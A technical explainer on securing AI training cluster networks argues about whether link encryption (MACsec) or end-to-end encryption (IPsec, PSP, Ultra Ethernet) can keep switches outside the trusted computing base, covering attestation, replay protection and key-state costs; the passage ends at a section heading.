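# Keeping network switches outside the trusted computing base through link and transport encryption

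## Why a switch would need to be trusted, and the argument that it need not be

A network switch receives packets on one port and sends each out on another, towards the address in the packet's header. Training a large AI model uses thousands of specialised processors that continually exchange intermediate results, and much of that traffic passes through switches. Every switch runs firmware, and many also run a full operating system. A flaw or backdoor in that software could expose or corrupt the model being trained.

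Operators can deal with this risk by checking what firmware each switch runs and whether that firmware is sound. Alternatively, they can encrypt traffic before it reaches the first switch and decrypt it only after the last, so that the switches handle only ciphertext. Supporters of encryption argue that nobody would then need to verify switch firmware, because the switches would be outside the cluster's trusted computing base (the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for a stated security guarantee to hold).

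### The cluster and its networks

The processors are accelerators, which are GPUs or chips with a similar purpose, such as Google's TPUs. A compute node combines accelerators with ordinary CPUs, and short, fast links join several nodes into a rack. A large cluster has hundreds or thousands of racks, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC*. Network interface cards, which now run at 400 or 800 gigabits per second, connect the racks.

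Two kinds of network carry the training traffic. The scale-up network joins accelerators within a node or rack; NVIDIA's NVLink is one example. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) gives it a reach of up to 10 metres and a target delay below a microsecond. The scale-out network joins the servers of the whole cluster over links of 10 to 150 metres. The scale-up network is much faster. VentureBeat lists 1.8 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth for each GPU in NVIDIA's Blackwell racks and 3.6 for the newer Rubin, while an 800-gigabit network card moves 0.1 terabytes per second in each direction. Scale-up networks also have switches. Broadcom (2026) describes single tiers of Ethernet switches that join 128, 256, 512 or more accelerators.

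Scale-out switches are arranged in tiers. Leaf switches connect to the network cards, spine switches connect the leaves, and the largest networks add a "superspine" tier. IETF's *AI Fabric Bench* (2026), a draft on how to benchmark such networks, covers both two-tier and three-tier layouts. Hoefler and colleagues describe a small network with 64 endpoints in four groups of 16. A packet between two endpoints in the same group crosses three switches and can take any of four equally short routes. Between groups there are 16 routes. Conventional Ethernet keeps all the packets of one flow on one route, but Ultra Ethernet, a recent open standard for AI networks, lets the sender change a header value with every packet to spread the packets evenly over the switches. Fragments of a single long message can therefore pass through a large part of the network, so an operator gains little by vetting only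 a few important switches.

The traffic moves by remote direct memory access (RDMA). The sending network card reads data from one machine's memory, and the receiving card writes it directly into another's, without the CPU handling each transfer. The usual form on Ethernet is RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet), which uses a transport protocol taken from InfiniBand, an older high-performance network.

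Most transfers are part of collectives, operations in which many accelerators exchange or combine data. In an all-reduce among N accelerators, accelerator i starts with a list of numbers gᵢ, and all of them finish with the sum g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N. Training uses all-reduce to sum gradients, which each accelerator computes from its own share of the training data and which indicate how the model's weights (its learned parameters) should change. Every copy of the model then applies the same change, given by the sum. In an all-to-all, each accelerator holds N blocks of data and sends block i to accelerator i, so each finishes with one block from every participant. Models that divide their work among specialised sub-networks on different accelerators use all-to-all to send activations, the intermediate outputs of a model's layers, to the right accelerators.

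### What a switch can do with plaintext

RDMA has no encryption or authentication of its own, as *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) points out. Unless the operator adds encryption, every switch on the path can read every packet.

The simplest way to abuse a switch is to make it copy traffic. Many switches can mirror a port, sending a duplicate of its traffic to another port for diagnosis, and the same function can send gradients or weights to an unauthorized machine. The original transfer doesn't change, so neither endpoint detects the copying. Over a long training run, a switch that carries the weights when servers load or save them could send the entire model to a thief.

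A switch can also alter values in transit. Ordinary checksums catch accidental errors, but they use no secret, so a switch that changes a packet can compute a new valid checksum for it. If the switch changes a value before the all-reduce finishes summing, the false value enters the total and every accelerator receives it.

RDMA adds a further danger because its packets carry information about where in memory the data should go. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium (2025), which publishes the Ultra Ethernet specification, lists "misplacement of data" among the aims of an attacker who inserts packets into the network. It also lists deleting, replicating, modifying and observing packets, and timing their arrival, among attackers' tools. Malicious firmware in a switch could do all of these because the switch is on the packets' path.

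### Trust is relative to a guarantee

In this field, a component is "trusted" if the security guarantee fails when the component misbehaves, whether or not anyone has good reason to rely on it. System designers therefore try to keep the trusted computing base small. Trusted execution environments do this inside a server by isolating code and data in a protected part of the processor. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) explains that even an operating system or hypervisor cannot read or tamper with the isolated code and data. This removes the hypervisor from the trusted computing base, but other components remain in it. For NVIDIA's H100 GPU, ACM Queue includes the firmware that runs on the GPU.

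Whether a switch is in the trusted computing base therefore depends on which guarantee is meant. The table gives the answer for four guarantees, first for a switch that carries plaintext and then for one that carries packets the endpoints have encrypted and authenticated.

| Guarantee | Switch carries plaintext | Switch carries authenticated ciphertext |
|---|---|---|
| Only the endpoints can read gradients and weights | Inside | Outside |
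| The receiver rejects any data that someone has altered | Inside | Outside |
| Nobody can tell which machines communicate, how much and when | Inside | Inside, unless the endpoints disguise the pattern |
| Data arrives on time | Inside | Inside |

As the last row shows, encryption cannot restore traffic when a switch stops forwarding it. Spare routes can carry traffic around one bad switch, but they rely on other switches. The same switch can therefore be untrusted for confidentiality while being trusted for availability.

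### Authenticated encryption

Encryption alone hides content. Authenticated encryption also lets the receiver detect changes, and the variant in nearly all the protocols for cluster networks is AES-GCM. It takes a secret key K, which the endpoints share, and a nonce N, a number that the sender never uses twice with the same key. From K and N the cipher generates a stream of pseudo-random bits S(K, N). The sender combines the stream with the plaintext P by exclusive-or, written ⊕, to get the ciphertext:

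C = P ⊕ S(K, N)

The sender then computes an integrity check value, usually 16 bytes long, from the key, the nonce, the ciphertext and any header fields that must stay readable but unchanged. The receiver repeats the computation and drops the packet if the two values differ. In Ultra Ethernet, for example, the IP addresses stay readable so that switches can route the packet, but Hoefler and colleagues note that the security layer authenticates them. A switch without the key can only guess the check value, and for a 4-kilobyte packet the chance that one guess succeeds is at most about 1 in 2¹²⁰.

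All of this depends on never reusing a nonce with the same key. If a sender encrypts two packets with the same key and nonce, the keystreams are identical, and XORing the ciphertexts cancels them out: C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂. An eavesdropper who knows or can guess one plaintext can then recover the other. In AES-GCM, even one repetition also leaks information that an attacker can use to forge check values, which compromises integrity as well as secrecy.

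The check value misses one attack, in which a switch stores a genuine packet and delivers it again later. The packet passes the check because it is unchanged. A repeated RDMA write could overwrite the current gradients with last minute's. Receivers therefore need a replay counter. The sender numbers its packets, the check value covers the number, and the receiver refuses any number that it has already accepted or that is too old.

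### Attestation

Encryption shifts the need for trust from the switch to whoever holds the key, and a key is only as safe as the device that stores it. Attestation lets a remote party check a device's identity and the firmware it started, using evidence signed by the device.

1. As the device starts, each stage of its boot code computes a cryptographic hash, or "measurement", of the next stage before handing over control.
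2. A remote verifier sends the device a fresh random number, so that the device cannot answer with an old report.
3. The device signs the measurements and the random number with a private key that its manufacturer built into the hardware.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurements with a list of expected values.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a design for renting out machines that belong to strangers. A key service holds the key to each virtual machine's encrypted disk and releases it only when attestation shows that the measurements match. The virtual machine cannot boot without this key. The machines repeat attestation about every 72 minutes because a report describes the device at only one moment.

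A correct report establishes only which firmware started. Someone must still judge whether that firmware is free of serious flaws. For switches, this means obtaining reference values from every vendor for every firmware version, and repeating the judgement at each update. Encrypting the traffic is attractive in practice because it avoids this work.

### The argument in six premises

The case for leaving switches unverified needs more than a good cipher. Written out in full, it runs:

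1. All content stays encrypted and authenticated across every switch.
2. Only endpoints that deserve trust hold the keys.
3. No switch needs to read or change the content.
4. The cost of encryption is bearable.
5. What stays visible to the switches is harmless, or the endpoints can hide it.
6. Dropping and delaying packets does not break the guarantee sought.

Conclusion: attestation of the switches is unnecessary.

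If content stays encrypted across every switch, including those in the scale-up network, and only trustworthy endpoints hold the keys, a malicious switch can neither read the content nor alter it unnoticed. This does not hold if a switch decrypts each packet and encrypts it again for the next cable. It also does not hold for the design in *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers*, which encrypts RDMA traffic inside programmable switches because network cards with built-in encryption are expensive. A switch that performs the encryption must have the key, so it remains in the trusted computing base.

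The third and fourth premises concern whether operators will leave encryption on. Some clusters save bandwidth by having their switches add up gradients in transit, but an ordinary switch cannot add numbers encrypted with AES-GCM. *Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with In-Network Aggregation* (2019), which proposed such a system, acknowledged this conflict and suggested that operators "might simply forego encryption for ML training traffic" given the speed they would gain. Operators who turn encryption off, whether to let switches add gradients or because encryption slows the training run, put the switches back in the trusted computing base.

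Whether the fifth and sixth premises are true depends on what the operator guarantees. Suppose an operator promises a customer that the weights will not leak and that no altered data will enter the training run. If a switch halts the run, the operator has still kept both promises. But if the operator has also promised to finish by a certain date, the sixth premise is false for that cluster, however strong the encryption. Similarly, packet sizes and timing may matter a great deal to someone who wants to hide what kind of model is being trained, though they may not matter to someone protecting only the weights.

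### Who holds the view

The Ultra Ethernet Consortium states most directly that switches need not be trusted. Its specification adopts a "zero trust" architecture in which switches "are not trusted" and the "trust anchor" is the part of the endpoint hardware (roughly, the network card) that does the encryption. The encryption layer is optional, so this trust model applies only to clusters that turn it on. Version 1.0.3, from July 2026, keeps the sections on trust and on switches, and the Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026) list no change to either.

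The consortium does not defend all six premises, though. It puts both inference from encrypted traffic and a switch's tampering with congestion markings out of scope, although it grants that such tampering could cause a denial of service. It leaves endpoint attestation and key distribution to whoever builds the system. It firmly commits to the first premise, assumes the second, and does not say whether the fifth and sixth hold for a given cluster.

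Google came to a similar view as a cloud operator. Google Cloud's *Encryption in transit* (2025) claims that encryption removes the need for Google, its customers or end users "to trust the lower layers of the network". Google uses its own encryption protocol, PSP, which network cards can run in hardware, both between and within its data centres. This goes further than its earlier practice. Dark Reading's *Google Sheds Light on Data Encryption Practices* reported that Google's virtual network automatically encrypted traffic between virtual machines when it crossed a physical boundary outside Google's control. Under that policy, an operator still trusts its own switches because of the building they are in. An earlier edition of Google Cloud's paper used the same boundary for its general commitment, though it already promised encryption for all traffic between virtual machines in a customer's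 private network. Even the 2025 edition does not cover the links that matter most to training, NVLink and ICI (the interconnect between TPUs), which are separate from the networks it describes.

Designers of confidential computing, which runs workloads in trusted execution environments, start from a harsher assumption. Tinfoil (2026), a company in that market, assumes that an adversary with access to the host machine can read and write any data outside the chip's boundary, and concludes that all data must be encrypted and authenticated before it leaves. This reasoning also applies to a switch, since it is outside the chip. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Enforcing Attestable Workflows across Untrusted Networks*, build a system on the same division. It releases keys only to endpoints whose hardware measurements pass verification, and encrypts the data sent between them. Cisco (2025), which makes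 switches, relies on established encryption protocols for data in transit and reserves trusted execution environments for data in use.

*TruSDN* (2017), an older alternative, keeps the switches in the trusted computing base and aims to make them trustworthy. It runs software switches inside trusted execution environments, and an orchestrator under the customer's control attests them before it provides any keys.

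NVIDIA has shipped products that rely on trusted switches and products that do not. On its Hopper generation, a mode called Protected PCIe lets one confidential virtual machine use eight GPUs and the four switches that join them. NVIDIA's release notes state that traffic between the GPUs is not encrypted in this mode, so NVIDIA counts the switches as part of the protected system, and its attestation measures the configuration of both the GPUs and the switches. Attesting the switches does not protect data on the wires. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, acknowledges that a physical attack could compromise the data there, but says the equipment to decode NVLink may be hard to obtain. With the Blackwell generation, NVIDIA offers confidential computing across up to eight GPUs with the NVLink traffic encrypted.

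## Encrypting each cable compared with encrypting between network cards

Suppose server A sends a gradient to server B, and the two servers are in different groups of a leaf-and-spine network. Each packet travels from A's network card through A's leaf switch, a spine switch and B's leaf switch to B's card, crossing four cables. The operator can encrypt it separately for each cable or once for the whole trip.

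Encrypting each cable is called link encryption, and its standard protocol on Ethernet is MACsec (IEEE 802.1AE). The device at the far end of each cable decrypts the traffic. With end-to-end encryption, the packet stays encrypted through every switch between the two network cards. IPsec is the established protocol for this, and PSP, which Google designed, is a newer one for large data centres. All three protocols can use the same cipher, AES-GCM, but link and end-to-end encryption differ in which devices hold the keys, and therefore in where the gradient exists in plaintext.

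| Point on the route | MACsec on each cable | IPsec or PSP between the cards |
|---|---|---|
| Server A, up to the encryption stage of its card | Plaintext | Plaintext |
| Cable from A to its leaf switch | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |
| A's leaf switch | **Plaintext** | Ciphertext |
| Cable from leaf to spine | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |
| Spine switch | **Plaintext** | Ciphertext |
| Cable from spine to leaf | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |
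| B's leaf switch | **Plaintext** | Ciphertext |
| Cable from leaf to B | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |
| Server B, after the decryption stage of its card | Plaintext | Plaintext |

### What the packet contains

Inavolu and Hasan (2026), in *MACsec-Protected RDMA on DPUs*, set out the parts of a RoCE packet in the order in which they travel:

- an Ethernet header, with the hardware addresses of the two devices on the current cable
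- an IP header, with the addresses of the two servers
- a UDP header, whose destination port is always 4791 for RoCE
- a transport header, with the type of operation, the number of the connection (in RDMA, a "queue pair") and a packet sequence number
- for a write, a further RDMA header with the destination address in B's memory, the length, and a "remote key" that authorises access to that part of memory
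- the gradient itself
- two checksums

The remote key is only an access code, and a switch can read it if it isn't encrypted. A switch that also reads the memory address and the current sequence number can forge a write into B's memory. The encryption therefore needs to cover the RDMA headers as well as the gradient.

### How MACsec works

MACsec leaves the two Ethernet addresses readable and inserts a security tag of 8 or 16 bytes after them. The tag starts with a type code that marks the frame as MACsec. It also holds a 2-bit association number, which indicates the key in use, and a 32-bit packet number. The longer form adds an 8-byte identifier for the sending port. Everything that followed the addresses in the original frame, including the IP header, comes next and is normally encrypted. A 16-byte integrity check value follows and covers the addresses, the tag and the encrypted data.

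The devices at the two ends of a cable get their keys through the MACsec Key Agreement protocol, which is part of a companion standard, IEEE 802.1X:

1. Both devices start with the same long-term key. An administrator may have typed it into each of them, or they may have obtained it by logging in to an authentication server.
2. From this key, each device derives one key for authenticating the agreement messages and another for encrypting the session keys inside them.
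3. The devices elect one of themselves as key server. It generates a random session key and sends it to the other in encrypted form.
4. Both devices encrypt traffic with the session key until the key server distributes a new one. The association number in each frame tells the receiver which key to use, so the change does not interrupt traffic.

The packet number rises by one with every frame. Together with the port identifier, it forms the AES-GCM nonce, which must never repeat under one key. It also lets the receiver reject replayed frames. A 32-bit packet number is too short at current speeds. An 800-gigabit link carries about 24 million 4-kilobyte packets per second, so it would use up all 2³² numbers and need a new key about every three minutes. A later extension to the standard therefore uses 64-bit packet numbers. Each frame still carries only the lower 32 bits, because the receiver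 can work out the rest.

### Why each switch decrypts and encrypts again

Large training networks usually route by IP address, and MACsec encrypts the IP header. A's leaf switch therefore has to open the frame to find out where it should go:

1. The input port checks the frame and decrypts it with the session key for the cable from A.
2. The switch reads the destination IP address and picks an output port towards a spine switch.
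3. It replaces both Ethernet addresses with those for the next cable, and lowers the hop limit in the IP header by one.
4. The output port encrypts the result with the session key for the next cable and adds a new packet number and check value.

The gradient is in the switch's memory as plaintext from the end of the first step to the start of the fourth. Even if the switch could read the IP address without decrypting, it would still need a key for the third step, because the check value covers the Ethernet addresses and the switch has to compute a new one when it changes them. The spine switch and B's leaf switch repeat the process.

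MACsec stops an attacker who clips an optical splitter to a fibre or splices a device into a cable. If the switch requires MACsec on every port, it also stops someone who plugs a machine into a spare port, since that machine has no long-term key. These are real threats where cables run between buildings or where many people can reach the racks.

MACsec does not protect against the switch itself. Malicious firmware can copy the packets just as it could without encryption. If it changes the gradient between decryption and encryption, the output port computes a valid check value for the altered gradient, and B cannot detect the change. *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI*, a Semiconductor Engineering article that promotes encryption designs from the chip company Rambus, describes the same limit, stating that "every device in the chain must be trusted to prevent data exposure". Rambus also sells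 MACsec designs, so it had no commercial reason to overstate the weakness.

So with MACsec alone, the first premise of the argument for unverified switches is false. When senders spread packets over many routes, the trusted computing base includes nearly every switch in the network.

### When MACsec frames can cross switches unopened

MACsec is a link protocol, but it can also encrypt traffic all the way between two endpoints with switches in between, only if none of those switches needs to look inside the frame.

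The switches must forward frames by their Ethernet addresses and leave those addresses unchanged, so they cannot route by IP. If the switches use VLAN tags (labels that divide one physical network into several virtual ones), the endpoints have to place the tags outside the encrypted part. Key agreement messages go by default to a reserved Ethernet address that ordinary switches do not forward, so the endpoints have to use a different one. If packets can take several routes, each receiver has to tolerate some reordering when it checks packet numbers.

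An operator whose network routes by IP can still meet these conditions by wrapping each MACsec frame in an outer IP packet, as tunnelling protocols such as VXLAN do. The switches then route on the outer header alone, but they cannot read the inner IP addresses or ports, which they would normally use to spread traffic over several routes. The endpoints can either agree a separate key for each pair, which creates as many keys as IPsec does, or share a key among a group, which lets any member read the others' traffic.

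Readers cannot tell from the word "MACsec" in a product description whether the switches are trusted. Inavolu and Hasan encrypt RDMA traffic with MACsec on a DPU (a network card with its own processors), just before the packets leave the port. They list a "rogue switch" among the threats to unencrypted traffic, next to passive taps. Their design protects against taps, but it protects against a rogue switch only if the switch forwards the frames without decrypting them, and they describe no switches between the two DPUs. If the DPU at each end has a MACsec session with its leaf switch, the leaf switch can read all the traffic.

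### How IPsec works on a network card

IPsec encrypts above the Ethernet layer, so a switch can route a packet by its IP header without holding a key. ESP (Encapsulating Security Payload) is the part of IPsec that carries the encrypted data. Two network cards that send to each other need two security associations, one for each direction of traffic. Each association holds the key, the algorithm, a packet counter and the receiver's record of recent packet numbers.

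Each packet has an ESP header with two 32-bit fields. The Security Parameter Index (SPI) identifies the association for the receiver, and the sequence number protects against replay. As with MACsec, the endpoints can keep a 64-bit counter and send only its lower half. With AES-GCM, an 8-byte value for building the nonce usually follows the header. The encrypted data comes next, followed by the integrity check value.

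The two servers usually agree on keys using IKEv2 (Internet Key Exchange version 2). Their software first exchanges temporary public values, which each side uses to compute the same secret. A switch that relays these values cannot compute the secret. Each side then proves its identity, for example with a certificate, so that a switch cannot pose as B and agree on a key with A. They derive the keys for their associations from the shared secret and load them into their network cards.

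The operating system can run IPsec itself, but RDMA transfers bypass the operating system. Inavolu and Hasan point out that neither the kernel's IPsec nor its TLS (the protocol behind secure websites) can encrypt this traffic, so a server with kernel IPsec switched on may still send its gradients unencrypted. The network card has to encrypt the traffic "inline", meaning as a stage in its own packet processing. A's card builds the RoCE packet, encrypts it and sends it. B's card checks and decrypts the packet before its RDMA engine acts on any of the headers.

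IPsec has two modes. In transport mode, the card keeps the original IP header and encrypts everything after it:

Ethernet | IP | ESP header | **UDP | RDMA headers | gradient | RoCE checksum** | check value

The parts in bold are encrypted in transit. A switch can read which two servers are communicating, but not the connection number, the memory address or the remote key. It also cannot forge a write, because B's card drops any packet with a wrong check value before it reaches the RDMA engine.

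In tunnel mode, the card encrypts the original IP header as well and puts a new one in front. This suits a cloud in which many virtual machines share a server, because the outer header contains only the servers' addresses and those of the virtual machines stay hidden from the switches. On a cluster where each server has a single tenant, the inner and outer addresses may well be the same, in which case tunnel mode adds bytes for little benefit.

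### Load balancing and reordered packets

Encrypting the UDP header interferes with the way that many networks spread their load. When a leaf switch has n equally good routes, it commonly chooses among them with a hash:

route = hash(source IP, destination IP, protocol, source port, destination port) mod n

RoCE always uses the same destination port, so senders vary the source port to give different connections different routes. Once ESP encrypts the ports, the remaining fields that switches use to choose a route are the same for every packet between two cards. All their traffic then takes one route, even if 16 are available, and two heavy transfers that share a route slow each other down.

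The sender can restore some variety to the hash input by wrapping the ESP packet in a new UDP header with a readable source port. It can also set up several associations between the same two cards, if the switches can include the SPI in the hash. Other networks avoid the hash and let each switch send each packet by the least busy route. This works without readable ports, but packets then arrive out of order, and the replay check has to allow for that.

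An ESP receiver checks for replays with a sliding window. Let T be the highest sequence number it has accepted and W the size of the window. A packet with number s gets one of three treatments:

- If s > T, the receiver verifies the check value, accepts the packet and sets T to s.
- If T − W < s ≤ T, the receiver accepts the packet provided that the check value is right and s has not arrived before.
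- If s ≤ T − W, the receiver drops the packet as too old.

Suppose W is 64, a common default, and packet 1000 takes a congested route while packets 1001 to 1064 take faster ones. By the time packet 1000 arrives, T is 1064 and T − W is 1000, so the receiver drops it although it is genuine. If one association uses all of an 800-gigabit card's bandwidth, 64 packets of 4 kilobytes pass in about 2.6 microseconds, so a route that is slower than the others by that much will lose packets. The RDMA transport has to resend them, and many RoCE implementations also resend everything that followed them.

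A larger window solves this but takes more memory. A window of 4,096 packets tolerates a delay of about 170 microseconds at the same speed and needs one bit per packet, or 512 bytes for each association. A smaller window is enough when a card divides its bandwidth among thousands of partners, because it sends few packets to each in any microsecond. The risk is greatest in collectives that arrange the accelerators in a ring, where each card sends nearly all its data to one neighbour.

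### PSP: deriving keys instead of storing them

IPsec requires each card to keep a record for every association, which Google decided could not work at its scale. *Announcing PSP's cryptographic hardware offload at scale is now open source* (Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh, 2022) explains that Google's machines serve many tenants at once, so Google wanted a separate key for each connection. That meant keys for millions of live connections and up to 100,000 new ones per second. At 256 bytes for each direction, records for 10 million connections would need about 5 gigabytes of memory on the card, far more than ordinary hardware offers. IPsec also did not support a separate key per connection.

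PSP (the letters stand for "PSP Security Protocol") removes the stored keys on the receiving side. Each card generates a secret device key that never leaves it. The card computes every key for incoming traffic from this device key and an index, which PSP also calls an SPI:

K = KDF(device key, SPI)

KDF is a key derivation function. It always gives the same output for the same inputs, but nobody can compute the output without the device key, or work back from K to the device key. A transfer from A to B goes like this:

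1. A asks B for a key.
2. B's card picks an unused SPI and computes K. B sends both to A over a channel that is already secure.
3. A's server keeps K in its own memory and hands it to A's card along with each packet to be sent.
4. A's card encrypts the packet with K and writes the SPI into the PSP header.
5. B's card reads the SPI, computes K again from its device key, and checks and decrypts the packet. It can then forget K.

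For traffic in the other direction, A's card generates a key from its own device key. The card performs the derivation in step 5 at line speed, according to NetDevConf's *PSP security protocol intro for netdev developers* (2024), a slide deck by Google and Intel engineers. Only the sender has to store a key for each connection. This is acceptable, according to Linux kernel documentation's *PSP Security Protocol*, because a sender can wait briefly while it fetches a key from slow memory, whereas a receiver that waits may have to drop packets that are still arriving.

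The device key needs regular replacement, because anyone who obtained it could decrypt all the traffic sent to that card. *Formal verification of the PSP Security Protocol* (Chan, 2024) describes how each card holds two 256-bit device keys, one of them active. When the active key expires or runs out of SPIs, the other becomes active. The card replaces the old key with a new random value at the next change. Operators usually rotate the keys daily. A connection that lasts longer than two rotations, as in a training run that takes weeks, will stop working unless it gets a new key in time.

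PSP also takes its nonces from a different source, a precise clock reading, because keeping a packet counter for each connection would use the memory that PSP is meant to save. According to the NetDevConf slides, adjusting the clock could repeat a value. AES-GCM is unsafe when a nonce repeats, so PSP's security depends on the cards' clocks working correctly.

### Counting the keys for 10,000 endpoints

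Take a cluster with 10,000 network cards, each of which sends to all the others. The number of pairs is

10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2 = 49,995,000

IPsec needs two associations per pair of cards, one in each direction, or 99,990,000 in all. The sender and the receiver each store a record of every association, which makes 199,980,000 records. At Google's figure of 256 bytes per record, they take up about 51 gigabytes across the cluster, or 5.1 megabytes on each card.

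This total assumes one key per direction for each pair of cards. Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh worked out the case where every connection has its own key and each pair has 1,000 connections, which gives each card about 10 million connections.

| Scheme | Receive state per card | Send state per card |
|---|---|---|
| MACsec, one cable per card | 1 record | 1 record |
| IPsec, one key per direction for each pair | 9,999 records, 2.56 MB | 9,999 records, 2.56 MB |
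| IPsec, 1,000 connections per pair | 9,999,000 records, 2.56 GB | 9,999,000 records, 2.56 GB |
| PSP, one key per direction for each pair | 2 device keys, 64 bytes | 9,999 keys, 0.32 MB, in server memory |
| PSP, 1,000 connections per pair | 2 device keys, 64 bytes | 9,999,000 keys, 0.32 GB, in server memory |

The PSP figures assume 256-bit keys and leave out other bookkeeping. MACsec needs so little state because a card shares keys only with the switch at the other end of its cable, however large the cluster is. Because the switch holds those keys, it can read the traffic.

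Google's case against IPsec is weaker for a cluster that trains one model for one owner. Such a cluster has no tenants to separate, so one key per pair may be enough, and 5 megabytes per card is a thousandth of the amount that led Google to reject IPsec. Most collectives also involve fewer partners than the worst case assumed here. In a ring, for example, each accelerator sends to a single neighbour. But Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh reported that the IPsec hardware of 2022 was built for a few tunnels between sites. A replay window of 4,096 packets would also add another 5.1 megabytes on each card. An operator who wants IPsec between thousands of cards has to check how many associations the chosen card can hold at full speed.

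### What PSP leaves unprotected

A PSP packet keeps its IP header, followed by a new UDP header, the PSP header with the SPI and nonce, the encrypted data and the integrity check value. The sender can vary the UDP source port, so the usual hash spreads PSP traffic over several routes. Google wanted its network staff to see which application a packet belonged to, so PSP has a "crypt offset" setting that leaves the first part of the inner packet readable but still authenticated. If an operator sets the offset far enough into a RoCE packet to expose the remote key, a switch can read that key but cannot forge a write without K.

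PSP's check value covers the packet only from the PSP header onward, so the outer IP and UDP headers are protected only by ordinary checksums, which a switch can recompute. If a switch changes the destination address and the packet goes to another card, that card derives a different key and rejects the packet. If the source address is false, B's card still decrypts the packet successfully, because it finds the key from the SPI alone. The software above the card therefore has to check that the SPI belongs to the connection named in the headers. Linux does this for TCP and drops the packet if they don't match.

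IPsec in transport mode has the same gap, because ESP does not authenticate the IP header in front of it. *IP Authentication Header* (Kent, 2005) specifies a separate IPsec protocol for authenticating that header, but it doesn't encrypt anything, and PSP has no equivalent. Switches must still be able to lower the hop limit and mark packets to report congestion, so no end-to-end check value can cover those fields.

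Replay is a more serious gap for training traffic. PSP has no sliding window and relies on the protocol inside it to reject old packets. This works for TCP, which can timestamp each packet and discard those that are out of date. RoCE has only its 24-bit sequence number. One connection using the full bandwidth of an 800-gigabit card would run through all 16.8 million values in about 0.7 seconds and start again. A switch that had stored an encrypted packet could wait until its sequence number recurred, hold back the genuine packet, and deliver the stored one instead. The check value would still be valid, because the key usually stays the same for a day or more. An operator who runs RoCE over PSP therefore needs a replay check at some other layer before claiming that no switch can alter a training run unnoticed.

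Chan's thesis offers some assurance about the rest of the design. Chan modelled PSP in ProVerif, an automated tool for finding attacks on protocols, and assumed an adversary who can read or tamper with every message on the network, which covers a malicious switch. ProVerif confirmed that the payload stays secret and authentic and that connections stay isolated from each other, though some of the proofs hold only under certain conditions. The analysis found no weaknesses beyond replay and the injection of bad data, which the PSP specification already documents and leaves to upper-layer software. However, it treats the ciphers as perfect, so it cannot detect flaws in a particular card, such as a clock that repeats a nonce.

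### Where the protocols stand in 2026

Network devices from Broadcom, Intel, NVIDIA and others now implement PSP, as does Linux from version 6.18, according to NetDevConf's *What's next for the PSP Security Protocol*. Current hardware follows Google's original specification. Developers are discussing a next version, which may add extensions for confidential computing and for cards that serve several hosts.

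The Linux version of PSP does not yet help most training traffic, because it encrypts only TCP connections. It also has no software fallback for servers whose network cards lack PSP. Each connection begins as ordinary TCP and changes to PSP later. Before the change, nothing authenticates the TCP sequence numbers, so a switch could shift them to delete the beginning of the protected data. The Linux kernel documentation suggests that applications concerned about this attack send a special message to mark the start of PSP.

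Google remains the best-documented user. In 2022, Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh wrote that Google used PSP for internal traffic and for cloud customers, but kept IPsec for links between sites that involve other companies' equipment. According to Google Cloud's *Encryption from the load balancer to the backends*, Google's encryption of traffic between virtual machines also covers separate private networks that a customer has connected. End-to-end encryption is already routine for these customers, but it ends at the edge of Google's infrastructure, so they rely on Google's key handling instead of its switches.

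PSP still lacks a standard way to exchange keys. IKEv2 in its usual form cannot supply them, because it derives keys from values that both sides contribute, while in PSP the receiver's card computes the key. In *Using the Internet Key Exchange Protocol Version 2 (IKEv2) for PSP Key Management*, Smyslov (2026) proposes that the two servers first use IKEv2 to authenticate each other and set up an encrypted channel. Each server then sends the other the key for the traffic it will receive. A server that sent its key earlier might be giving it to an impostor. The proposal is an individual draft that expires on October 5, 2026, and its security considerations section is still blank.

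The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains IPsec, is working on a successor to ESP. *Enhanced Encapsulating Security Payload (EESP)* (Klassert, Antony and Hopps, 2026) addresses several of the problems that arise in data centres. Enhanced ESP always authenticates the data it encrypts, and it has a crypt offset like PSP's. It also adds a readable 16-bit Session ID, which can identify a flow inside the encrypted traffic and so could help switches spread their load. The previous year's version (Klassert, Antony and Hopps, 2025) had a separate option for identifying flows, which the new version has dropped.

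The Session ID can also divide an association into parts, each with its own packet counter. If a sender used one part for each route, packets sharing a counter would stay roughly in order, and a small replay window would be enough. Endpoints can also agree to turn replay protection off in a data centre where a higher layer provides it. For RoCE, turning it off would bring back the problem with 24-bit sequence numbers. Enhanced ESP is on the IETF's standards track, but the August 2026 text is still a draft, and the protocol has no assigned number that network cards could use to recognise it.

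A further proposal would let Enhanced ESP derive its keys as PSP does. Xia, Jiang and Yue (2026), in *Stateless Encryption Profile for Enhanced Encapsulating Security Payload (EESP)*, have AI clusters among their intended uses. Their general form is

data key = KDF(master secret, label, context, length)

The context includes identifiers for the group of endpoints and for the device or connection, along with an epoch number that changes over time. The draft does not yet specify the exact function, and it has no general solution to replay attacks for receivers that store nothing.

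This design differs from PSP in its master secret. In PSP, each card has its own device key, so an attacker who extracts one can read only the traffic sent to that card. Xia and colleagues derive the master secret from root keys that many endpoints share, so a single compromised endpoint can expose the whole group's traffic. But sharing the root keys also lets two members of a group communicate without first exchanging a key. Ultra Ethernet's security layer also derives keys from a secret that a group shares.

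Xia and colleagues' layout for AI clusters divides the cluster into trusted domains and joins them through devices labelled "DPU/Switch". Such a device can decrypt traffic with one domain's key and re-encrypt it with the next domain's. Xia and colleagues recommend strict limits on the plaintext and keys that these devices can access. An operator who uses a switch for this job puts it back in the trusted computing base, as MACsec does, even though the protocol on either side of it is end-to-end.

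## How Ultra Ethernet encrypts traffic between endpoints

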